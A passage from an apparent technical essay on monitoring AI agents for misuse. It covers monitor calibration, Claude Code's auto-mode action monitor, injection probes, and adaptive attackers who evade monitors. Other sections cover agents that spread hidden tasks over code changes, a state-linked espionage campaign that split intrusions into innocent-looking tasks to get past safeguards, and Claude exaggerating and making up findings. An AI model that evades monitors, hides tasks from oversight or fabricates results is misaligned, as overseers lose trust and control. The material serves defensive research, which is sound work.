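The text patterns had high recall because they flagged almost everything. On average, they first flagged a run five steps before the agent went wrong, and their timing was no better than chance. Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors in general are unsuited to watching agents in real time, but they tested only this set of patterns, a smaller set of behavioural rules, and a hybrid.

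The language model's 89% doesn't mean it would do much better than the monitors in the October benchmark. In the coding runs, the agent departs from a legitimate task, so there is a clear moment to detect. The user in a split task has a harmful goal from the start, and the preparation serves it. The harm begins gradually, which probably explains much of the difficulty with timing.

A monitor could also respond differently as the evidence grows. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained one that can let an action continue, ask for clarification, or stop it. They labelled the step where the risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks a rule, and the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm. The training rewards then depend on the stage:

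| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible risk | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Visible risk, no rule broken yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| The action breaks a rule, but there will be another chance to prevent harm | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| A rule is already broken, and there will be another chance | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Under this scheme, a monitor that questioned the draft email would probably earn a reward, whereas the October benchmark gives it no credit.

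The four-billion-parameter version first intervened at the last useful step in 29.7% of harmful runs, one step earlier in 29.4%, and two or more steps earlier in 19.5%. In the remaining 21.3%, it intervened too late or not at all. It also interrupted 20% of harmless runs, twice the limit in the October benchmark. The 20% includes both blocks and questions about risks that the monitor rated at least 50 out of 100, so some interruptions may have been minor.

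Asking the user a question helps when the agent has misunderstood them or obeyed an injection, but not when the user is the attacker. For split tasks, it may be better for an early flag to trigger closer checks for the rest of the run, such as a stronger monitor or a review of the user's earlier sessions.

### Blocking one action at a time

An operator can also make early flags less disruptive by blocking only the suspicious action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that does this for the company's coding agent. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to a single retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks a person.

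The monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see tool results, because they can contain prompt injections, or the agent's explanations, because they could persuade it to approve dangerous actions. When Anthropic included both, the monitor got worse at detecting actions that went beyond the user's request. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, so including the user's messages worked better overall.

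A separate probe scans tool results for injections. If it finds one, it adds a warning to the agent's context and lets the run continue, so a mistaken warning does little harm. The system also checks a lead agent's instructions to a sub-agent before the sub-agent receives them, because inside the sub-agent's run they would look like requests from the user.

The action monitor works in two stages. A quick first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check with reasoning then re-examined the flagged actions, which reduced false blocks to 0.4%. The second check also let more dangerous actions through, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had asked for. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

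If every block ended the run and false blocks were independent, a false-block rate of 0.4% per action would cut short more than half of runs with 200 harmless actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the monitor with people who approve each action. The company had a vendor show each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. They may have been less careful in the test environment than they would be with their own projects.

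Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to insert artificial attacks into real coding runs. The monitor's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the company gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. In a separate test of 72 injection scenarios, each tried 10 times, no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on. Even without permission checks, attacks on the company's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so this test is weak evidence of how much the monitor helps.

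Like CaMeL, this monitor relies on the user's messages to decide what the agent may do, so it is better suited to accidents and injections than to split tasks. It has a list of actions it should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service, but the user can still switch auto mode off or run the command themselves.

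## Testing a monitor: false alarms, rare misuse and attackers who adapt

Each monitor in the earlier sections faced its own attacks, harmless cases and threshold, so an operator can't compare the published figures directly or assume that they will hold for other traffic. To find out, the operator has to run a test, in this order:

1. Write down what counts as harm, and choose what the monitor will read.
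2. Collect harmless cases, including some that resemble attacks.
3. Set the threshold on harmless cases that play no further part in the test.
4. Measure recall at that threshold, which must not produce more false alarms than the operator can handle.
5. Let testers who know the defence try to get past it.

### Rules, harmless cases and thresholds

Whether a request is an attack depends on the agent's job, so in each test case Azarafrooz gives the agent one of seven job descriptions, each with a list of prohibitions. A customer support agent, for example, may answer questions about orders but may not reveal internal systems. The company with the secret organisation chart might decide that the names of a few team heads are harmless but a full set of reporting lines is not. If someone can collect the reporting lines over several sessions, the test has to include attempts to do so. No written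 rule covers every kind of harm, so Pramod and colleagues expect test results to overstate how safe a system is in real use.

The harmless cases should include people who look like attackers, such as a supplier who deals with many teams or a new employee who keeps asking who does what. The operator should report the results for these cases separately, because an average that includes many easy cases would hide them.

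The harmless cases for setting the threshold should come from the traffic the monitor will read. Cunningham and colleagues set both their older system and their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the older system refused nearly twice as often as the exchange classifier.

Coarse scores can also leave an operator without a good threshold. Pramod and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate agents' actions in whole numbers from 1 to 10. A threshold of 9 flagged 14.5% of harmless runs, over their 10% limit, and a threshold of 10 flagged none. They had to use 10, which gave a recall of only 55% despite an AUC of 0.946. For most other models, they averaged five scores per message, which gives more thresholds to choose from.

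### When misuse is rare

Suppose an operator handles 1,000,000 agent runs, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor has a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 10%, about what the action-in-context monitor achieved on split tasks. It flags 94 harmful runs and 99,990 harmless ones. Reviewers would have to read more than 1,000 flagged runs, on average, to find a harmful one.

If the team can review only 1,000 flags, the false-positive rate has to be much lower. With $N$ runs, $H$ of them harmful, a recall of $r$ and room for $B$ reviews, the highest affordable rate is

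$$\frac{B - rH}{N - H} = \frac{1{,}000 - 94}{999{,}900} \approx 0.09\%.$$

That is about 110 times lower than 10%. Recall barely changes the result, since a monitor that caught only half of the attacks could have a false alarm rate of at most 0.095%. But a stricter threshold usually catches fewer attacks, and a test at a 10% false alarm rate doesn't measure how many fewer.

A monitor can have a high AUC and still miss most harmful replies at a low false-positive rate. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested several monitors at a false-positive rate of 1%. On one set of jailbreaks, the guard model Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.93 but missed 61% of the harmful replies. On another set, a probe with an AUC of 0.95 missed 62%. Even a false-positive rate of 1% would give this operator about 10,000 false flags.

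Many papers report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. F1 depends on how common attacks are in the test set. The monitor with 94% recall and 10% false positives would have an F1 of 0.92 on a test set that is half attacks, but about 0.002 on the million runs. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason.

### How errors add up over a run

A rate that sounds low for one message can be high for a long run. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and the errors are independent, the share of harmless 200-message runs with at least one flag is

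$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%.$$

This would mean about 181,000 false flags in the example. To stay within 0.09% per run, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one message in 220,000.

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose all the false flags come from 1% of harmless runs, in which the monitor flags one message in ten. The average false-alarm rate is still 0.1% per message, but the monitor flags about 1% of harmless runs instead of 18%, and the users behind those runs are flagged repeatedly.

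A monitor can flag some kinds of use far more often than others. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards trigger, a less capable model answers instead. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a coding benchmark. An operator with many programmers among its customers could learn little from the average about how often they would be flagged.

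A better approach is to set the threshold on whole runs, as Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) do in *E-valuator*. They built their method to stop agents heading for a wrong answer, but it works with any score. For a misuse monitor, the operator would take a sample of harmless runs, record the highest score in each, and choose a threshold near the top of that list. The monitor flags a run if any of its scores exceeds the threshold, so the threshold directly controls the share of harmless runs that get flagged, regardless of how long the runs are or how errors within a run are related.

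The method also shows how many harmless runs the operator needs. To be confident, with a chance of error of at most $\delta$, that the false-positive rate is no higher than $\alpha$, the number of runs must be at least

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

For a false-alarm rate of 10% and a 5% chance of error, 29 harmless runs are enough to set the threshold. For a rate of 0.09%, the operator needs about 3,300, and with only that many, the threshold has to be the highest score in the sample. A larger sample would allow a lower threshold, which could catch more attacks. Pramod and colleagues evaluated their monitors on 525 harmless runs of split tasks. Even if a monitor had flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.57%, or 5,700 false flags per million harmless runs.

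Sadhuka and colleagues also replace the raw scores with a measure of how strongly all the scores so far point to a bad run:

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{bad}}(S_1, \dots, S_t)}{p_{\text{good}}(S_1, \dots, S_t)}.$$

$M_t$ is the probability of seeing the scores $S_1$ to $S_t$ in a bad run, divided by the probability of seeing them in a good run. If the operator knew both probabilities exactly, the chance of $M_t$ ever reaching 1,000 in a good run would be at most one in 1,000, however long the run. In practice, the operator has to estimate them from labelled examples of good and bad runs, so this limit may not hold, and the operator still has to set the threshold using the sample of good runs. Real examples of misuse may also be scarce when only one run in 10,000 is harmful.

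The guarantee covers false alarms, not missed attacks. It holds only if future harmless runs resemble the sample, so the operator should repeat the calibration when the agent, its tools or its customers change.

### Adding a second monitor

A cheap monitor can pass its flags to a more careful one, as in Anthropic's cascade. Suppose the second monitor flags 90% of the harmful runs it receives and 0.9% of the harmless ones:

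| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| After the first monitor | 94 | 99,990 |
| After the second monitor | 85 | 900 |

The team now has 985 flags to review, and about one in 12 is a real attack. Recall for the whole system has fallen from 94% to 85%, but the second monitor read only a tenth of the traffic.

These figures hold only if the 0.9% applies to the harmless runs that the first monitor flagged, which are the ones that look most suspicious. If the operator measured it on ordinary traffic and both monitors wrongly flag the same runs, nearly 9,000 false flags could remain instead of 900. The operator should test the second monitor on flags from the first. Combining different kinds of monitor also helps. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Koran and colleagues, in which three diverse monitors brought 2.4 times the improvement of three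 copies of the same one.

Not every flag needs a human reviewer. At the reported rate, Fable 5's safeguards could trigger in up to 50,000 of a million sessions, far too many for the team in the example to review, but the system automatically sends flagged requests to another model. Anthropic now sends flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Users whose harmless requests are flagged still get a weaker answer. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

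### What a wider view costs

Pramod and colleagues calculate the cost of monitoring a run as

$$\text{cost} = \kappa_{\text{in}} \times \text{tokens read} + \kappa_{\text{out}} \times \text{tokens written},$$

where the two $\kappa$ are prices per token. The view and the cadence mostly determine how much the monitor reads. For a run of 200 messages with 500 tokens each, the totals are:

| What the monitor reads | Tokens |
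|---|---|
| Each message once | 100,000 |
| The whole run so far, after every message | 10,050,000 |
| The whole run so far, after every tenth message | 1,050,000 |

Reusing stored computation for the unchanged part of the run makes rereading cheaper. Checking less often also saves money, but a harm window can then open and close between checks. In the October benchmark, the typical harm window for a prompt injection was two messages long, so a check after every tenth message would fall inside it only about one time in five.

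A monitor that must approve an action before it happens also makes the user wait. With one prompt that Pramod and colleagues tested on Qwen3.6 27B, step-by-step reasoning raised the monitor's output from 235 to 23,573 tokens per run. At 100 tokens per second, generating that output would take almost four minutes instead of about two seconds. Azarafrooz's full-log judge avoids repeated checks by giving one verdict after a batch of sessions, but the attack may have succeeded by then.

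A smaller model is cheaper and faster but misses more attacks, and how many more depends on the type of attack. Pramod and colleagues ran the action-in-context monitor on two sizes of Qwen3.5. Going from 27 billion parameters to two billion lowered recall from 94.9% to 77.9% on split tasks and from 99.8% to 46.3% on prompt injections. An operator who tested the small model only on split tasks would not expect it to miss more than half of the prompt injections.

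### Signs of a misleading result

Several choices can make a monitor look better than it is:

- The testers chose the threshold on the test data. For Gemma, Pramod and colleagues found that this made no difference to recall on average but raised the share of timely flags by about 12 percentage points. Other settings can have the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for combining pairs of classifiers on their test set, though equal weights did almost as well for the best pair.
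- The harmless cases are too easy. All the false alarms from Azarafrooz's full-log judge, for example, came from cases that resembled attacks.
- The attacks are already on the monitor's list, as both were in the Magnet test.
- The same model wrote the data and judged it, as Gemma did in the October benchmark, although Pramod and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with other models. In the study by Aremu and colleagues, a Qwen guard helped to label the replies as harmful or harmless, and another Qwen guard was one of the monitors under test.

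### Letting attackers adapt

A test on recorded attacks shows how a monitor handles attackers who don't know about it. Aremu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the monitor works and can practise on a substitute monitor, but can't see what the real one flags. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies that each monitor missed at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Monitor | Attacker ignores the monitor | Attacker practises on a substitute |
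|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90 | 85 |
| Qwen3Guard | 88 | 79 |
| Probe | 75 | 93 |
| Activation watermark | 68 | 37 |

The probe got much worse, because an attacker who trains a similar probe ends up with nearly the same one. The two guards, which were already missing most attacks, improved slightly. That improvement is probably misleading, because the attacker practised on a smaller Qwen guard instead of copies of the two real guards, which are public. Aremu and colleagues point out that an attack that gets past an exact copy of a public monitor will also get past the original.

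The activation watermark is their own defence. They fine-tune the model so that its activations line up with a secret random direction whenever a reply breaks the rules, and the monitor checks for that direction. An attacker who doesn't know the direction has to practise on a different one, and most of the resulting attacks fail. But the attacker could skip the practice and use the ordinary attack, which the monitor missed 68% of the time, so 68% is a fairer figure for this defence than the 37% for practised attacks. It still did better than the other monitors. The fine-tuning also lowered the model's scores on most benchmarks, by up to 2.2 percentage points.

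How much an attacker can change also matters. When Pramod and colleagues let Gemma reword recorded runs, it got past their monitors in at most five of 40 cases. They contrast this with two other tests from 2026 in which the agent was the attacker and chose its own actions. In SLEIGHT-Bench, by Najt and colleagues, a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor with a 1% false-positive rate missed 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten trials. Hills and colleagues had agents spread a hidden task over several code changes, and at least 65% of these attacks succeeded. Showing the monitor more history didn't solve the problem, but a stateful monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicious changes caught them.

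A user who splits a task has more freedom than Gemma had and less than these agents had, because the user chooses the requests but not the agent's exact actions. Testers should therefore be able to change the plan as well as the wording, try again after a failure, and start new sessions if a real user could. The operator should keep the threshold fixed throughout.

Testers also have to check that attacks that get past the monitor still do harm. In early trials by Pramod and colleagues, rewriting a whole run removed the harm 30% to 60% of the time. Without this check, a test would count harmless runs as missed attacks.

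A small test in which few attacks succeed is weak evidence of safety. If testers fail in all 40 attempts, the true success rate could still be about 7%. The action-in-context monitor let through none of the 40 reworded injections at a threshold of 1.2 out of 10, which an attack could pass only by looking almost perfectly innocent at every step. At a threshold of 5, it let through two.

In the study by Aremu and colleagues, the attacker learned nothing from failed attempts because the attacker never saw the monitor's verdicts. A monitor that blocks replies gives the attacker feedback each time, and UK AISI's automated attack needed nothing more. A silent monitor avoids this but lets the harmful reply through, so its value depends on what the provider does with the flag.

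## After a flag: reported misuse operations, bans and linked accounts

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group of users had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

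The group's software had Claude divide each intrusion into small technical tasks for separate sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates from the pace and number of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The operators had to check the results because Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made up data.

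The group's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic does not say when the activity began, so it is unclear how long it went unnoticed. Over the next ten days, the company investigated, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its cyberattack classifiers and began building a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

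Claude helped the group divide up the work and kept notes on the whole attack's progress, so some of the traffic revealed far more than a single innocent task would have. The group could have hidden more by planning the attack with a private model.

### How providers found split work

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them split the work in different ways.

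| Operation | How the work was split | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian malware and phishing | Harmless-looking web-development requests, from free accounts in 16 one-person organisations | Not stated |
| Missile software in Yemen | Many sessions, none of which revealed the full purpose | Internal investigation into suspected weapons work |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | One person using 29 accounts in turn | Internal investigation |
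| Purchasing for Russian defence customers | Ordinary requests for quotes, tender documents and suppliers | Breaches of its usage and regional rules |
| Dating apps with hidden AI personas | Chat, suggested replies and images from different companies' models | Not stated |

The last column is vague because Anthropic often names the kind of investigation but not the signal that started it. Publishing the signal would help attackers avoid detection, but without it, other providers can't tell which kind of monitor would have worked.

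The Iranian case gives the clearest evidence that splitting up the work helps attackers. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic reports that its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the smaller requests, so it is unclear how much splitting helped.

In the dating case, even a monitor that read whole conversations would have had little evidence of misuse. More than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no exchange showed that the app was charging people who believed they were talking to a human.

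OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests ChatGPT refused. The developer used several accounts to ask for building blocks that had legitimate uses, then probably assembled them elsewhere. The same code kept reappearing across conversations, which suggested the developer was still working on it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes another Russian-speaking developer, who used each account for a single conversation about one small improvement, then abandoned it and opened another with a temporary email address. Tracking each account's history across conversations would not have helped, because each account had only one. OpenAI still found the accounts through its large-scale search for cyber abuse. It doesn't explain how it linked them, but pieces of one program can resemble each other even when the accounts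 have nothing else in common.

### What banned accounts leave out

A list of banned accounts can't show how many attackers a provider missed. If a provider bans 100 attackers, its recall is 100% if there were no others and 10% if there were 900 more.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques. An attacker who spread small requests over many accounts would leave little detail in each, so the sample probably underrepresents such attacks.

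The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. To see how much it could matter, suppose that riskier attackers made up half of all attackers throughout the year, and that Anthropic always caught 40% of the others. If it caught 20% of the riskier attackers in the first half and 51% in the second, their share of the bans would be

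$$\frac{20}{20+40} \approx 33\% \quad \text{and then} \quad \frac{51}{51+40} \approx 56\%.$$

Better detection could therefore explain the whole rise, but it would have to be much better. So a change in attackers' behaviour probably explains some of the rise, though the bans alone can't show how much.

The study is more useful for showing which signals fail. The espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used only 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number, and several low-risk accounts used more. A monitor that counted suspicious techniques would therefore have ranked the group well below the top. The group stood out because its software let Claude carry out many steps in sequence with little human help. Anthropic is now developing signals for this kind of automation.

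A provider can estimate what it misses by having testers run split attacks from ordinary-looking accounts. It can also take the attackers that outsiders report and count how many its monitors had already flagged. If the monitors had flagged only four out of ten, they may be missing more than half of such attackers. Both estimates are rough, because testers may not behave like real attackers, and outsiders mostly notice operations that are already visible.

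### What each response can still prevent

Once a monitor raises a flag, the provider has several options:

| Response | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the reply | The user receiving the next piece | Use of earlier answers, or another attempt |
| End the session | Further actions in an agent's run | A new session |
| Have a person review the account | Continuing misuse that a monitor can't judge | Harm before the reviewer decides |
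| Suspend the account | Further use of that account | Use of work already delivered, or a new account |
| Check the user's identity | Cheap replacement accounts | Use of a stolen or borrowed identity |
| Give verified users wider access | Needless blocks on legitimate work | Misuse by someone who passes the check |

Blocking replies can keep an attacker from using the strongest models. Anthropic describes a researcher who turned to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because classifiers blocked such work on stronger models, and spent weeks planning risky bird flu experiments with them. The company estimates that the weaker models gave only limited help, mainly with data analysis and planning.

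A refusal doesn't stop an attacker who can manage without the answer. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online smear campaign against a Japanese politician. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI learned this because the user still had an account. An immediate ban would have prevented further use of the account, but OpenAI would not have seen the report.

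Human review suits slow attacks. If a customer collects an organisation chart over several months, a reviewer has time to read the conversations and find out whether the customer is a genuine supplier. An agent that sends several requests a second may finish before anyone starts reading, so the provider would have to pause the run before reviewing it.

Providers often suspend an account after the attacker has already received something useful. The group in Yemen had already test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation software that didn't need Claude. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to write a mass-surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The ban ended Claude's help with the software, but the platform kept working because it runs on local models.

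Banned users also return. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the application to a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator returned within days and later routed biology questions to more permissive models.

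Bans may encourage attackers to split their work. When an Iranian influence operation returned to ChatGPT after a ban, OpenAI found that the operators were keeping parts of their work more separate than before.

Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return. Anthropic can require them when it sees signs that someone is reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Determined criminals can still get around such checks. One group in the same report used automated tools to pass identity checks on other companies' services, and tricked victims into completing further checks for it.

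Some harm is easier to stop outside the AI service. OpenAI got a code-hosting company to remove the second malware developer's program, which protected people who might otherwise have downloaded it. A company that learns of a break-in can lock the intruder out, whether or not the AI service bans the intruder's account.

### Verified access for security and biology

Security testers and biologists often need answers that would also help an attacker. Anthropic sends some of the riskier security work through a Cyber Verification Program, so that defenders can continue while other users face stricter limits. It argues that advanced biology needs a similar arrangement, because a classifier can't reliably work out a user's intent from a technical question.

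Verifying a person's identity doesn't establish what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Such a researcher could pass an identity check and honestly describe the project as harmless. A provider would also have to assess the institution and keep monitoring the work after granting access.

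### What an account can't show

To follow an attacker who uses several accounts, a provider has to work out which accounts belong together. In one case, Anthropic connected two groups of Chinese accounts through shared infrastructure. In another, the accounts of an Iranian opposition campaign shared no infrastructure, but they used the same AI agent platform and followed the same playbook. An email address can also link an account to phishing. OpenAI's companion case study on phishing, also called *Cyber Operation* (2025), mentions an address that someone used both to register a ChatGPT account and, reportedly, to send phishing messages.

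Weaker similarities between accounts can suggest a link that doesn't exist. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a social media account that posted images previously shared by another operation. OpenAI judged that this was not enough to prove a connection, since anyone can copy an image. Two unrelated users could just as easily ask a chatbot similar questions.

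Attackers can also buy new accounts in bulk. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that they automate registration, switch between accounts, and use other software to hide who is sending the requests. Google disables the accounts it finds, but a ban has little effect when a program can open a replacement.

The opposite problem arises when many people share one account. Anthropic found a reseller whose account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A monitor that tracks what an account has obtained would combine all the customers' requests. It might flag an attack that no single customer was attempting, or miss a real one among the other requests.

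Stolen access keys also put different people's traffic under one account. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys and switched between them to blend in with the owners' normal traffic. Any flag would have pointed to the owner first. Suspending the key would stop the thief but could also shut down the owner's product, so the provider should contact the owner and replace the key.

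Linking accounts within one company can't reveal the parts of an operation that ran elsewhere. The dating-app operator used Claude for conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for paid human workers, and an image model for profile pictures, so each provider saw only part of the business. When attackers run open-weight models on their own computers, there may be no provider at all. OpenAI saw references to locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models in the Chinese user's reports only because the user had pasted those reports into ChatGPT.

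### Sharing signals between companies

Providers can learn about some of the activity they can't see themselves by warning each other. A tip from OpenAI about a user who had returned after a ban led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots political posts in Kenya. Social media and messaging companies can also help, because they see what users do with a model's answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that started the investigation, and OpenAI later passed further signals to other companies and the authorities.

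The companies typically share details such as web domains and account names. This works well once someone has identified an operation, but it doesn't help anyone recognise the first harmless-looking pieces. If a user asks three companies one innocent question each, none of them has a reason to warn the others. Comparing all their traffic might reveal the pattern, but the companies would have to exchange the conversations of millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

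Sharing warnings between providers can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly bans a researcher and the others copy the ban, the researcher could lose access to every leading model at once. A warning should therefore state the evidence and whether a person has reviewed it, and the receiving provider should check the evidence itself before acting. The sender also needs a way to withdraw a mistaken warning.

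### How long to keep records

A provider can't link a conversation to an earlier one that it has deleted. If the person who wants the organisation chart asked one question every ten days, a provider that keeps conversations for 30 days would have about three questions to compare, while one that keeps them for a year would have about 36.

Some customers have agreements under which the provider stores no conversations, and the virus-research platform used such a service to hide its content. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires storing at least some conversations and having information about users and their institutions. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, some with notable potential for misuse.

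Most of those efforts were ordinary civilian science, so the search also shows how retention reduces privacy. A longer record exposes more private conversations if someone steals it or staff misuse it. The conversations can also contain information about people who never chose to use the service. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese AI companies, had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. The requests included working passwords and surveillance data about a named target.

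The law may also limit retention. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose it is used for requires. Preventing misuse can be such a purpose, but the company still has to justify how long it keeps the data.

Longer records also give a monitor more chances to flag innocent people, as the earlier example of a permanent inventory showed. Researchers are especially at risk because their normal work can look like preparation for an attack. One scientist in Anthropic's report used Claude to study animal venoms in search of painkillers, but the same methods could help someone design a paralysing toxin. Anthropic banned the account for connecting from an unsupported region, so the ban is not evidence that the research was harmful. The company withheld the names of the scientists in its biology cases and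 said it was not accusing them of intending harm.

A provider could limit the damage by deleting most conversations after a short period, keeping those from flagged accounts for longer, and storing only a small inventory for everyone else. Access rules and a log of who reads the conversations would reduce misuse by staff. But the inventory might not trigger a flag until months after the first questions, when the provider would already have deleted the conversations that a reviewer needs to check the flag.
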